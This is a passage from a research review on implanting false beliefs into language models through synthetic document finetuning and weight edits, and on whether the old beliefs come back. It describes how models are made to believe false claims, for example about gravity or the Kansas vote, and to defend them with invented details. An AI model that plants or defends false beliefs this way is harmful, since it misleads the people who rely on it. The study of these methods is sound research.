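| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The edited relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |

The model learned every edit but almost never inferred the dependent fact. Its average error on that fact's probability rose from 0.34 to 0.59. It didn't even come to believe the edited claim with "is true" added.

This is the clearest support for the premise that dependent beliefs don't change when a fact is edited. However, the model had only 83 million parameters and seemed not to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean even before the edit. Hase and colleagues say that a larger model might do better. The edit also stated only one claim, whereas synthetic documents describe many of a claim's consequences.

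### Documents that describe the consequences

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with AlphaEdit, a mechanistic method that extends MEMIT, on three kinds of indirect question. In downstream tasks, the model does something practical that the implanted claim should affect, such as building a web page with a cake recipe. Causal implication questions are about a direct consequence of the claim but don't mention it, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for its ovens. Fermi estimates are rough calculations of a quantity that would differ if the claim were true.

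AlphaEdit did badly on all three. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without producing a coherent set of beliefs. SDF did well on downstream tasks except in the egregious class, and the implanted beliefs affected answers several logical steps away from the implanted fact. For example, the model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

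With SDF, then, at least some dependent beliefs change along with the implanted fact. The diversity of the documents seems to be an important reason. Slocum and colleagues held the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Diversity made little difference to answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved answers to indirect ones.

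They conclude that diverse documents force the model to integrate the belief into its existing knowledge. A simpler explanation is that varied documents state more of the belief's consequences outright. Either way, more of the dependent beliefs would come to agree with the implanted one. But only the first explanation implies that the model will also revise dependent beliefs that no document covers.

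Egregiously false claims matter most for entrenchment, and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) was less successful at getting models to use these claims in practical tasks. This is consistent with the idea that when a claim has many dependent beliefs, more of them stay unchanged after the claim is overwritten. It is equally consistent with the model never fully adopting these claims because they are so implausible.

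### Why well-connected facts suffer more damage

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to other facts that a model already knows, whether or not they depend on the edited one. They built a graph by having a language model propose facts, keeping those they could confirm in Wikidata, and linking any two that share an entity. The graph has 100,015 entities and 432,562 facts of 39 types, and each question has one clearly correct answer.

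Each experiment replaced one answer with a plausible alternative, such as making Lyon the capital of France. The researchers finetuned LoRA adapters on 150 question-and-answer pairs that stated the new claim, mixed with 500 other pairs to protect unrelated knowledge. They tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links away from the changed fact. The flip rate is the share of facts that the model got right before the update and wrong afterwards.

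They tested four recent models, and pooled about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a tested fact.

| Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.3% |

The damage also reached far across the graph. In an experiment on preventing it, the flip rate for unprotected Qwen3.5-9B was 93.9% one link away, 79.6% at two links and 74.6% at five. Name similarity explained little of this, since its correlation with flipping was only 0.05.

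Zhang and colleagues measured a fact's connectedness by the in-degree of its answer, which is the number of facts in the graph that share that answer. In all four models, facts with well-connected answers flipped more often than facts with rare answers, even when the updated fact was itself obscure. If connections simply held beliefs in place, the well-connected facts should have flipped less often.

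The result doesn't refute the idea that dependents protect a belief, because in-degree, like other link counts, doesn't measure how much depends on a belief. For example, the fact that a small software company is based in the United States scores highly because the United States is the graph's most connected answer, but almost nothing depends on that fact. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in-degree describes only the answer, not the whole fact, and that the type of relation or how often the full statement appears may also matter. In-degree correlates only moderately with other measures of popularity (0.41 with how often an entity's name appears in Wikipedia and 0.26 with page views).

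Guessing could also produce the pattern. A model that hasn't learned where a company is based may answer "the United States" and be right. The experiment would count this as knowledge, and a small change to the weights could easily change the guess. Guesses are much less often right when the answer is rare, so the rare facts that pass the initial test are more likely to be ones the model has learned.

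Most of the flips were also collateral damage, whereas entrenchment concerns which beliefs an agent gives up when they conflict. Moving France's capital to Lyon gives a model no reason to change its answer about a fact five links away. Some changes close to the update may have been sensible revisions, but the flip rate would count these as errors too, since it compares every answer with the original. Updates may also damage facts that have no link to them. When the researchers made 100 CounterFact updates at once, Qwen3.5-9B lost 89.9% of the facts it had known about different entities.

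The evidence is weaker for the second claim, that updates to well-connected facts do more damage to other facts. The pattern was clear for Qwen3.5-9B and noisier for the other models. In the prevention experiment, with ten updates of each kind and no protection, the average flip rate was higher after updates to rare facts (85.1%) than after updates to popular ones (80.5%).

The high flip rates matter for the premise that dependents stay in place. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, a model needed five dependents to overturn an implant that started at odds of 99 to 1. If finetuning destroyed 36% of them, the average flip rate across the four models, the displaced belief would need to start with about eight dependents for five to survive. Zhang and colleagues used one finetuning setup, with many restatements of a single claim, and caution that other kinds of training may have different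 effects. SDF uses far more varied text, so it may destroy fewer dependents.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers to a small set of well-connected facts elsewhere in the graph. This lowered the average flip rate for Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8% to 68.0%, compared with 74.7% when they protected randomly chosen facts and 71.6% when they protected rare ones. Connectedness can't fully explain the improvement, because protecting rare facts worked better than protecting random ones. Such protection has a drawback for someone implanting a false belief, since it may preserve the facts that contradict the implant.

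### Which facts support new inferences

Connectedness describes facts in the world, but whether a dependent belief changes with an implanted one may depend more on how the model represents those facts. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested which of its existing facts a model can build on. They took a relation the model knew, such as which continent a place is on, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. If Europe's label is "crab", for example, Paris is paired with "crab". They finetuned the model on some of these pairs, presented as details from a fictional novel, without revealing the rule. Then they asked about places they had left out, such as Munich. The model can answer "crab" only by using what it already knows about Munich and Paris.

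Before the finetuning, they measured how well a linear classifier could read the original answer (Europe) from the model's activations for the subject (Paris). They reduced the activations to 16 dimensions and tested the classifier only on subjects left out of its training. Across 70 relations, the classifier's performance correlated strongly with how well the model later labelled the new subjects, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

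A model's ability to recall a fact predicted success less strongly, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. Linear readability still correlated with success at 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large body of training text. They call facts that support new learning "active" and those that a model can only recall "inert".

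The models' mistakes also suggest that finetuning builds on the structure that the classifier reads. If a model labels Munich "zebra", it has treated Munich as if it were in Asia. In 21.5% of such errors, the wrong answer was among the classifier's three top-ranked answers, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors among subjects. It was among the original model's own top three in 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test the effect of changing a relation's readability.

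If the same holds for implants, overwriting two beliefs with equally many dependents could leave very different amounts of contrary evidence behind. The dependents may change with the implant if the model represents them in a form that new training can use, but otherwise the model may keep stating the old facts. This is still a prediction, because the labels in the fictional novel didn't contradict anything the models already believed. A direct test would measure linear readability before SDF, implant claims that contradict the model's existing beliefs, and check which dependents change even though no document mentions them.

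## Whether rewording and reasoning bring the old belief back

Some beliefs that depended on the displaced one survive training, but they can restore it only if the model uses them when it considers the implanted claim. A reworded question might prompt this by bringing up related facts, and long reasoning should make it more likely. Mechanistic edits often fail when the wording changes, though usually not because the old belief has returned. SDF implants mostly persist even when the model reasons for longer.

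### Rewording an edited fact

In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) edited CounterFact statements into Llama 2 7B one at a time and asked the model about each in several ways. They counted how often its response contained the new answer and, separately, how often it contained the old one.

| Question | ROME: new answer | ROME: old answer | MEMIT: new answer | MEMIT: old answer |
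|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 99.9% | – | 99.9% | – |
| Equivalent wording | 74.7% | 2.2% | 78.2% | 2.0% |
| Fill in the blank | 66.7% | 8.1% | 73.4% | 5.5% |
| Direct prompt after a profile of the subject | 55.7% | 26.3% | 81.2% | 14.5% |
| Pronoun instead of the subject's name, after a profile | 21.3% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 27.3% |
| User raises doubts | 16.9% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 33.9% |

When prompts were reworded without changing their meaning after a ROME edit, about a quarter of the responses lacked the new answer, but only 2.2% of all responses contained the old one. More than nine in ten of the responses that lacked the new answer therefore contained neither. This may be partly because the model didn't know many of the facts before the edit. Even with worked examples in the prompt, the unedited model gave the original answer for only 57% of the facts.

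Ma and colleagues found that the old answer came back far more often when the question followed a Wikipedia profile of the subject with that answer removed. They conclude that edits suppress old answers without erasing them. The model could also have inferred the answer from the profile, but either way, facts that support the old belief seem to have helped restore it. However, every prompt with added text included facts about the subject, so the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of a longer prompt. The profile also supplied the supporting facts, whereas the argument from dependence requires the model to recall them itself.

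Ma and colleagues took 50 facts that MEMIT had edited successfully and had GPT-4 play a user who chatted about related topics without mentioning the new answer. In 38% of the conversations, the edited model gave the new answer, later denied it and went back to the old one. In another 22%, it denied the new answer but did not settle on either one. For example, after an edit saying that Richard Dawkins wrote *Misery*, the model correctly stated that Dawkins is a biologist and then contradicted itself about who wrote the novel.

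These conversations are the best evidence that a model's own related beliefs can undermine an edit, but the model's output in them was often confused. 78% of the conversations contained obviously false claims, such as that the United Kingdom borders China, and 16% contained a claim that something real was fictional.

The figures for doubt are harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues used one prompt that only questioned the answer and another that objected to it and suggested the original, so a model could appear to return to its old belief by agreeing with the user. When they put the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights, the model kept the new answer under doubt only 1.3% of the time. To rule out simple agreement, researchers would need to raise the same doubts about an unedited model's true answers.

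### Whether well-connected facts fail more often

Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of connectedness, measured by the number of Wikidata links a fact's subject has. Connectedness made little difference on direct prompts. On reworded prompts, edits to highly connected subjects succeeded about 21 percentage points less often than average with ROME, and 13 points less often with MEMIT. The gaps were smaller when they sorted subjects by Wikipedia page views (14 and 11 points) or by the number of two-step paths between the subject and the original answer (9 and 7 points).

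This is the most direct early evidence that connectedness predicts whether an edit survives, and it points in the expected direction. But the researchers looked at one measure at a time. Subjects with many links also tend to have many readers, so popularity may account for part of the 21-point gap. The researchers also didn't control for the type of fact. Cities, for example, may have more links than athletes and be harder to edit for other reasons. As with other link counts, most of a subject's links may have nothing to do with the edited fact.

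The gap is also in how often the new answer appeared, not in how often the old one returned. The old answer appeared in only about 2% of reworded responses overall, so most of the extra failures among connected subjects may have been new errors. In that case, connectedness would predict which edits never properly took hold, rather than which old beliefs returned.

Another possibility is that models remember well-connected facts more firmly. Ma and colleagues found that models recall popular facts somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 for most types of fact. But Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that firm memories aren't always harder to overwrite. They sorted edits to Llama 3.1 8B by how confident the model had been in its earlier answer. After single edits, the new answer survived rewording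 in 61% of the confident cases and 40% of the others with AlphaEdit, and in 60% and 41% with MEMIT. ROME showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, 65% and 73%. A model's confidence in its old answer therefore doesn't explain the connectedness result in any simple way.

### When the new wording misses the edit

An edit can fail on a reworded question because the new wording doesn't activate the weights that changed. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this using a model with conditional memory. The model looks up a stored vector for each short sequence of tokens in its input, so it retrieves different vectors when a question is reworded. After 2,000 edits to CounterFact statements, one recent editing method succeeded on 99.1% of the original prompts but only 67.1% of paraphrases.

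EngramEdit generates several wordings of each fact before the edit and adjusts the vectors for all of them together. This raised success on unseen paraphrases to 97.0%. Half of the remaining failures came from the roughly 2% of paraphrases for which the model looked up none of the vectors adjusted for the fact.

Cai and colleagues adjusted vectors for each fact and left the rest of the network unchanged, so the old beliefs stored there were intact. When they switched off the adjusted vectors for a fact, the model on average went back to preferring the original answer. With the vectors on, rewording the question seldom undid the edit. An old belief and much of what supports it can evidently remain in a model without coming back whenever someone rewords the question.

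Edits learned from longer text can fail for a related reason. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) finetuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on passages that each contained several facts, then asked about the facts one by one. The models recalled facts from late in a passage much worse than facts from the beginning. On one measure of overlap with the correct answer, scores fell by up to 56%. When the researchers put the preceding part of the passage before the question, making sure it didn't contain the answer, the probability of the correct answer almost recovered.

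Zhou and colleagues call this context reliance and attribute it to how training assigns credit. Suppose a passage gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and then says that he won the 2022 World Cup. Training links "World Cup" to the combination of his name and the birth date, although only the name matters. To use invented numbers, suppose each cue adds 3 points to the new answer's score, and an older answer starts 4 points ahead. The new answer wins by 2 points when both cues are present, but with only the name it loses by 1 and the model gives the older answer. They prove a result of this kind for a simplified transformer after one training step.

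This failure complicates the study of entrenchment because it looks exactly like reversion. The old answer returns because a cue is missing, and dependent beliefs need not be involved. One check would be to put neutral text from the training documents, without the implanted claim, before the question. If the implanted claim then reappears, the model had learned it but the question alone didn't retrieve it.

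SDF should be less prone to context reliance because its documents state the claim in many different settings. But varied wording alone may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues trained on several paraphrases of each passage, recall got worse for facts at every position in the passage. Splitting the passages into single sentences helped later facts slightly but harmed earlier ones, perhaps because the sentences no longer showed what words such as "he" referred to. The researchers reduced context reliance by 45.2% with a training penalty that makes the model's predictions from the last few words match its predictions from the whole passage.

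### Longer reasoning after synthetic document finetuning

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of longer reasoning on six beliefs implanted in Qwen3-32B, two egregious, two subtle and two about events before the cutoff. They lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways, and each time also instructed it to think critically, question how reliable its knowledge was, and consider whether that knowledge contradicted other known facts. They therefore asked it to do much of what the argument from dependence requires.

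Extra reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. This held in all three classes, and also when the researchers showed the model full accounts of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely.

The model also began with one belief and ended with the other in 10% of traces or fewer. It was unlikely to switch whether it began with the true claim or the false one. Its final answer therefore depends largely on which answer it reaches first, and the reasoning that follows mostly elaborates on that answer.

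When the model changed sides, it usually moved from the implant to the truth on egregious facts and from the truth to the implant on more plausible ones. The first pattern would be expected if the model had, in a few traces, reached beliefs that contradict the implant. But the evidence for this is weak, because there were only two facts per class and few changes, and the classes reflect plausibility, not how many other beliefs depend on each fact. The second pattern shows that extra reasoning can also strengthen a false belief.

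In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, five dependents that each gave independent evidence for the old belief were enough to overturn an implant, and a reasoning trace of 1,200 tokens has room to mention many more. If that calculation is roughly right, either the model didn't use enough of the relevant facts, or training had changed those facts so that they no longer supported the old belief.

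### Multi-hop questions and edited reasoning models

Multi-hop questions, like the compositionality tests in RippleEdits, require a model to combine an edited fact with others. In the MQuAKE dataset, for example, a model that now names Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery* should also give the author's nationality as British, not American. These questions mainly test whether an edit spreads to its consequences, but a model that writes out its steps also has several chances to retrieve the old fact.

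Written reasoning can help an edit as well as threaten it. Cai and colleagues compared editing methods on 3,000 MQuAKE cases. EngramEdit was about as accurate as ordinary finetuning when the model had to answer immediately, but nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative when the model reasoned step by step. They attribute this to EngramEdit's broader coverage of wordings, which lets the model retrieve the new version of a fact when the intermediate steps mention it in new words.

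*Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) found, in tests on 300 MQuAKE questions, that putting a new fact in the prompt could interrupt the model's plan or change its reasoning path when the fact conflicted with the model's knowledge.

Mechanistic edits do worse in models trained to reason. Ren and colleagues found that single ROME edits produced the new answer 80% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only 36% of the time in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model of the same size. The figures for AlphaEdit were 83% and 43%. The reasoning model correctly answered 18% of questions about consequences and related facts after ROME edits, compared with 42% when the researchers retrieved the new fact and put it in the prompt.

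The same model's ROME edits survived rewording 42% of the time on a standard question set but only 18% of the time on a set about popular entities. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' connectedness result, although the two question sets also differ in other ways.

Ren and colleagues also published some of the model's reasoning from the failed cases. The model often began with the implanted answer, wrote "Wait", and then rejected that answer as it continued reasoning.

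| Question | Implanted answer | What the reasoning did | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was Eteocles's father? | Dagobert | Decided that Eteocles was a Frankish king | Clovis I |
| Who was Atreus's spouse? | Darius III | Noticed that Atreus is a Greek name and Darius a Persian king | No verified spouse |
| Which constellation is Tau Herculis in? | Hornax | Decided that Hornax was the name of the star | Hercules |

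In the Atreus case, the model recalled related facts and used them to reject the implant, as the argument from dependence predicts. But it didn't recover the original belief, since in Greek myth Atreus was married to Aerope. Eteocles was the son of Oedipus, so that answer was also a new error. The model recovered the truth only on the question about Tau Herculis, where the star's name reveals the answer. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how often each kind of failure occurs, but they do show that a reasoning model can discover that an implant is wrong without knowing the correct answer.

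An edit can also fail because it damages the model's ability to reason. After 100 ROME edits in a row, the model that Ren and colleagues studied scored zero on every mathematics test. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that finetuning, LoRA and another editing method all stopped Vision-R1, a reasoning model that accepts images, from producing its reasoning in the correct format. Researchers can't tell from a model in this state whether intact reasoning would have restored the old belief.

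Huang and colleagues found that models whose reasoning was still intact often rejected edits that contradicted an image. In one case, the edit identified a photograph of the central library of Mexico's national university as Brasenose College, Oxford. Edits like this one scored close to 100% on a standard test that feeds the model the target answer one token at a time and checks whether it predicts each next token. But when the model wrote freely, it recognised the building and rejected the edit. With the edit stated in the prompt, Vision-R1 accepted it and relied on it in 57.2% of cases where the image was compatible with it, but in only 10.8% where the two conflicted. The contrary evidence here was in the image, whereas the Qwen model in the SDF experiments had to recall it.

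### Two explanations for stable reasoning

Beliefs implanted by SDF may survive long reasoning because the model has integrated them. If training also changed the beliefs that depend on the implanted one, or if few beliefs ever depended on it, the model could search thoroughly and find little that contradicts it. Alternatively, the contradictions may remain and the model may not search for them.

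Sutradhar and Roger provide some support for integration. They trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B on one false fact each, using 10,000 documents per fact. With reasoning enabled, these models used their implanted facts when answering questions about causal implications and making rough estimates. Sutradhar and Roger then applied a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared when a model processed false claims it hadn't been trained on, but they were no more common for its own implanted fact than for true facts.

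This suggests that the models weren't internally representing their implants as false while affirming them. The implants could still have conflicted with the models' other beliefs, because a model that never compares a claim with its other beliefs would have no basis for marking it as false. The training may also have made the models less discerning, since they lost much of the original model's ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones.

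*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that when reasoning models reflect on an answer they have already given, they mostly monitor themselves superficially and rarely make substantial revisions. When explicitly prompted to reflect more richly, they corrected 69.3% of the cases they had previously failed to correct. If the same is true of implanted beliefs, a model could have the knowledge needed to reject one but not use it. However, these tests didn't involve implanted beliefs, and the instruction to look for contradictions had little effect in the Qwen experiments.

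The right explanation probably depends on the claim. Integration is plausible for a false account of a recent event, because the account contradicts few other beliefs and the training documents can cover most of its consequences. It is less plausible for inverse cube gravity, which the model accepted when solving physics problems but not when critiquing a text. The model evidently still had grounds for rejecting the law but didn't apply them to the problems.

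One could test this by asking the gravity model for facts such as the length of Neptune's year, each in a separate conversation, then showing it its answers and asking which law of gravity they fit. If it gave Neptune's year as 900 Earth years, training would have integrated the implanted law at least far enough to change that fact. If it answered 165 years and then returned to the inverse square law, the evidence against the implant would have been available to it all along. If it identified the conflict and still answered that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the third premise would fail.

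### What stronger reasoning models could change

The Qwen3-32B result may not hold for models that can make good use of more than 1,200 tokens. Slocum and colleagues point out that future training might teach models to question their own beliefs, since this could improve their judgement. But they think challenging deeply held factual beliefs may also remain a skill that few tasks reward. Greater size alone doesn't seem to weaken implanted beliefs. In three families of open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models held these beliefs at least as strongly as smaller ones.

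More thorough reasoning could also make connectedness matter more than it does now. Suppose three independent dependents contradict one implant and eight contradict another, with the same odds as in the earlier Bayesian calculation. A model that never considers more than three dependents would give both implants a probability of 79%. A model that could consider all eight would still give the first implant 79%, but the second only 1.5%. Connectedness could therefore have a large effect in a stronger reasoner even if it has no clear effect in a weak one, provided that training leaves the dependents unchanged.

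A stronger reasoner would also be better at explaining contradictions away. Sutradhar and Roger describe a model that accepted a false claim from its prompt, invented authorities to support it and dismissed the true account as outdated. They note that SDF models invent supporting details in a similar way. Developers can even train a model to favor the implanted belief. Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for following facts in its prompt over what it saw in an image, and the trained model followed the prompt in 96.9% of conflicts.

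To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could implant claims that a model finds equally plausible but that contradict different numbers of its beliefs, then test whether the claims survive at several lengths of reasoning. If the beliefs that depend on an old belief help restore it, the gap in survival between claims that contradict many beliefs and claims that contradict few should widen as the model reasons for longer. If the model mainly uses the extra reasoning to explain away the contradictions, the gap should stay about the same or shrink.

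## Whether new evidence and later training overturn the implant

A model that reasons on its own may never notice that an implanted belief contradicts its others. Researchers can avoid this problem by pointing out the contradiction. The model's response then tests the third premise of the argument from dependence, that a model that notices a conflict settles it in favour of the old belief.

### Contradictions, debate and doubt

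Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing this premise directly. For each implant, they found true facts that contradict it, pointed out the contradiction and challenged the model to respond. The SDF models kept their implants. They often answered that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding" of something, and continued to affirm both the implant and the facts that contradict it.

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that each dependent counts against the implant. But a model that can always find a vague way to reconcile the two in effect treats each dependent as neutral, so the implant stays as probable as it was, however many dependents the user lists.

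The researchers also had a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against each implant over four turns of debate. The SDF models kept most of their implants and often argued for them with details from the training documents. Models given the claim only in a prompt often abandoned it.

One published debate concerns the August 2022 vote in Kansas on an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters rejected it, but the model had been trained to believe that it passed by 52% to 48%. The opponent argued that such a narrow margin couldn't have changed the law so quickly. The model replied that high turnout in rural counties had decided the vote and that the result had revived an existing ban, both details from its universe context. The model's argument was stronger, since an amendment needs only a majority. The opponent didn't mention the real result or its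 consequences, such as the clinics that stayed open. The debate therefore shows that a model can defend an implanted belief with other beliefs that support it, but not that the implant would survive a good argument based on beliefs that depend on the old one.

When the researchers told SDF models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, belief fell only slightly. In another test, they trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' post describing SDF before using SDF to implant a belief, but this made no difference. SDF implants resist doubt much better than mechanistic edits, which often fail when a user questions them, and better than the claims that Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept from its prompt.

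The class of the claim mattered more for some challenges than for others.

| Challenge | Subtle claims and events before the cutoff | Egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from first principles | Belief falls slightly | Weaker for some claims |
| Debate an opponent for four turns | Belief mostly persists | Weaker for some claims |
| Find the error in a text that agrees with the implant | Belief mostly persists | Belief falls substantially |
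| Compare full accounts of the true and false worlds | Belief holds up better | Belief is low |

### Why the gravity model rejects its own law

In the critique test, Slocum and colleagues asked the model a question, took an answer that agreed with the implant, and told the model that a different model with some false beliefs had written it. They then asked the model to identify exactly what was false and answer the original question again. The gravity model, which used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, identified that law as the error.

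The third premise seems to explain this, but the instruction also reveals that the text contains a mistake, and a short answer about the formula for gravity has few places for one besides the formula itself. The Kansas story has many more. When the researchers gave the Kansas model the same instruction, it complained confusedly about whether the six-week ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. A useful control would be to show the gravity model a correct answer with the inverse square law and tell it that the author has false beliefs. If the model rejected that law as well, the critique test would mostly measure how suggestible the model is.

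Suggestion can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers showed models both accounts of the world and asked which was more likely to be true, without hinting at the answer, egregious implants still did badly. These two tests require the model to judge the law, whereas a physics problem about the force between two bodies only requires it to apply one. The gravity model may favour the old law whenever it considers the two together, but rarely do so unless prompted. In that case, the third premise would hold for this implant, but the second premise, that the model uses its knowledge without help, would fail.

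The old law may win because many other facts about the world depend on it, or because the formula F = Gm₁m₂/r² is familiar from thousands of textbooks. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the model's critique uses orbits and tides or only restates the correct formula.

### Evidence that the model finds

A model working as an agent may come across the truth without anyone arguing for it. Slocum and colleagues simulated this by writing the start of a response in which the model uses a web search tool and the tool returns a full account of the true facts. Belief in the implants fell substantially. The same account had the least effect in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), more when a user presented it, especially with confidence, and the most when it seemed to come from the web.

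In the reverse control, an unmodified model received a search result that supported the *false* account. For most classes of claim, it accepted the falsehood about as often as the SDF models accepted the truth.

If entrenchment helps restore a displaced belief, because other beliefs that depend on it survive, an SDF model should need less persuading to return to the truth than an ordinary model needs to leave it. The two needed roughly the same amount, which suggests that the old belief had no large advantage, at least for most classes. However, training on 40,000 documents that support the implant should make the SDF model harder to persuade, which could have offset such an advantage.

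### When a reason is withdrawn

New evidence sometimes removes a reason for a belief without contradicting the belief. Suppose a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F partly because of a culinary institute's study, and then learns that the institute has retracted the study. Doyle's reason maintenance system would keep the belief if there were another good reason for it, and drop it otherwise.

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested whether language models do the same with evidence in a conversation. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority and the model picks B. The user then withdraws B's priority, so the model should keep B only if B also has the highest score. They also adapted three existing reasoning tests and averaged the results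 over ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

| Task | Correct before the withdrawal | Correct afterwards, if the answer should stay | Correct afterwards, if it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Tracking events in short stories (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logical inference (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

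In three of the four tasks, the models did worse when they should have kept their answer. They often treated the loss of one reason as a reason against the conclusion. In some written reasoning, a model took the withdrawal of a candidate's priority to mean that the candidate had been removed, and compared only the other two scores. On the candidate task, reasoning briefly before answering raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% where the answer should have stayed the same. Instructions to review the remaining evidence raised it by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks, in the five models tested with them. Finetuning on examples of withdrawn support helped much more, but mostly on the kind of task the examples came from.

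A model like this could drop an implanted belief, or just as easily a true one, when someone discredits a single source for it, even if every other supporting belief is intact. So when a model drops a belief in a conversation, researchers can't assume that it weighed the remaining support. The beliefs in these tests came from the prompt, though, and implants in the weights may be less sensitive to losing one source. The SDF models in the debates made the opposite error and kept a conclusion after conceding many of the objections to it.

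### Training documents labelled as false

The counterevidence can also be in the training data. Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a notice saying that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. In a second version, they added a summary of the story that identified the false parts. In a third, the notice called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened only the egregious implants.

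When asked whether documents with these notices were trustworthy, the models cited the notices and recognised the content as false. Even without notices, the original Llama model rated the synthetic documents in most domains as highly artificial, but it still came to believe them after training.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Negation Neglect*. Training on documents that flagged a claim as false raised belief in the claim from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% reached with documents that lacked the flags.

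One plausible reason a disclaimer can fail to stop a model from learning a claim is that next-token prediction rewards the model for predicting the sentences that state the claim, with or without the disclaimer. A human reader can use the disclaimer to decide what to believe, but the training algorithm has no separate step in which the model decides whether to accept a document, so the model's knowledge of the disclaimer may never affect the weight update.

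The exception for egregious claims would fit the idea that entrenched beliefs resist change. A model with many reasons to reject inverse cube gravity might be more affected by a notice that supports those reasons. But a simpler explanation is that egregious implants need more documents than plausible ones. If a notice made each document half as effective, 40,000 documents would have the effect of 20,000, which would still be more than enough for the Kansas vote but would weaken the gravity implant. Repeating the experiment with only 5,000 documents per claim would help decide between the two explanations. If the simpler one is right, the notices should then weaken the plausible implants too.

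### Training on other facts

Developers often train a model further after changing a belief, usually on something unrelated. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) measured what this does to mechanistic edits in GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2. Finetuning impaired the edits, and updating all the weights destroyed a markedly larger share than LoRA or its variant DoRA did. Edits made with AlphaEdit may be fragile because the method confines them to directions that later training can overwrite without making the model worse at anything else. Such edits would lack the protection that, in Wimsatt and Schank's account of organisms, a trait gets when other traits depend on it.

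If so, an implant should last longer when the model has learned to use it in many ways. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, most of which conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before training the next.

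The researchers taught the model each fact either by repeating the same statement in two formats or by using 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. After learning the twentieth fact, the model trained only on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier nineteen, compared with 46% for the model trained only on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the corresponding scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

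The researchers then trained one fact into the model, followed by ten others, and varied the training in the two stages independently. The figures below are the share of questions about the first fact that the model answered correctly after both stages, across 24 first facts and three random seeds.

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
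|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Only the later training affected how well the first fact was retained. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 percentage points, while using them for the first fact changed it by −2.4 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. After a single write from repeated statements, models could often recite a fact but not apply it. Varied examples nearly closed that gap, but being able to use a belief in more ways didn't protect it here. SDF trains on about 1,600 times as many documents per claim, though, and might connect an implant to enough other beliefs to protect it.

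O'Neill and colleagues didn't control how far each kind of training moved the weights, and repeating one sentence moves them further than the same number of steps on varied text. The later repeated statements may therefore have done more damage simply because they moved the weights more. Some of that damage was general, since even with varied examples, accuracy on unrelated mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over the twenty writes.

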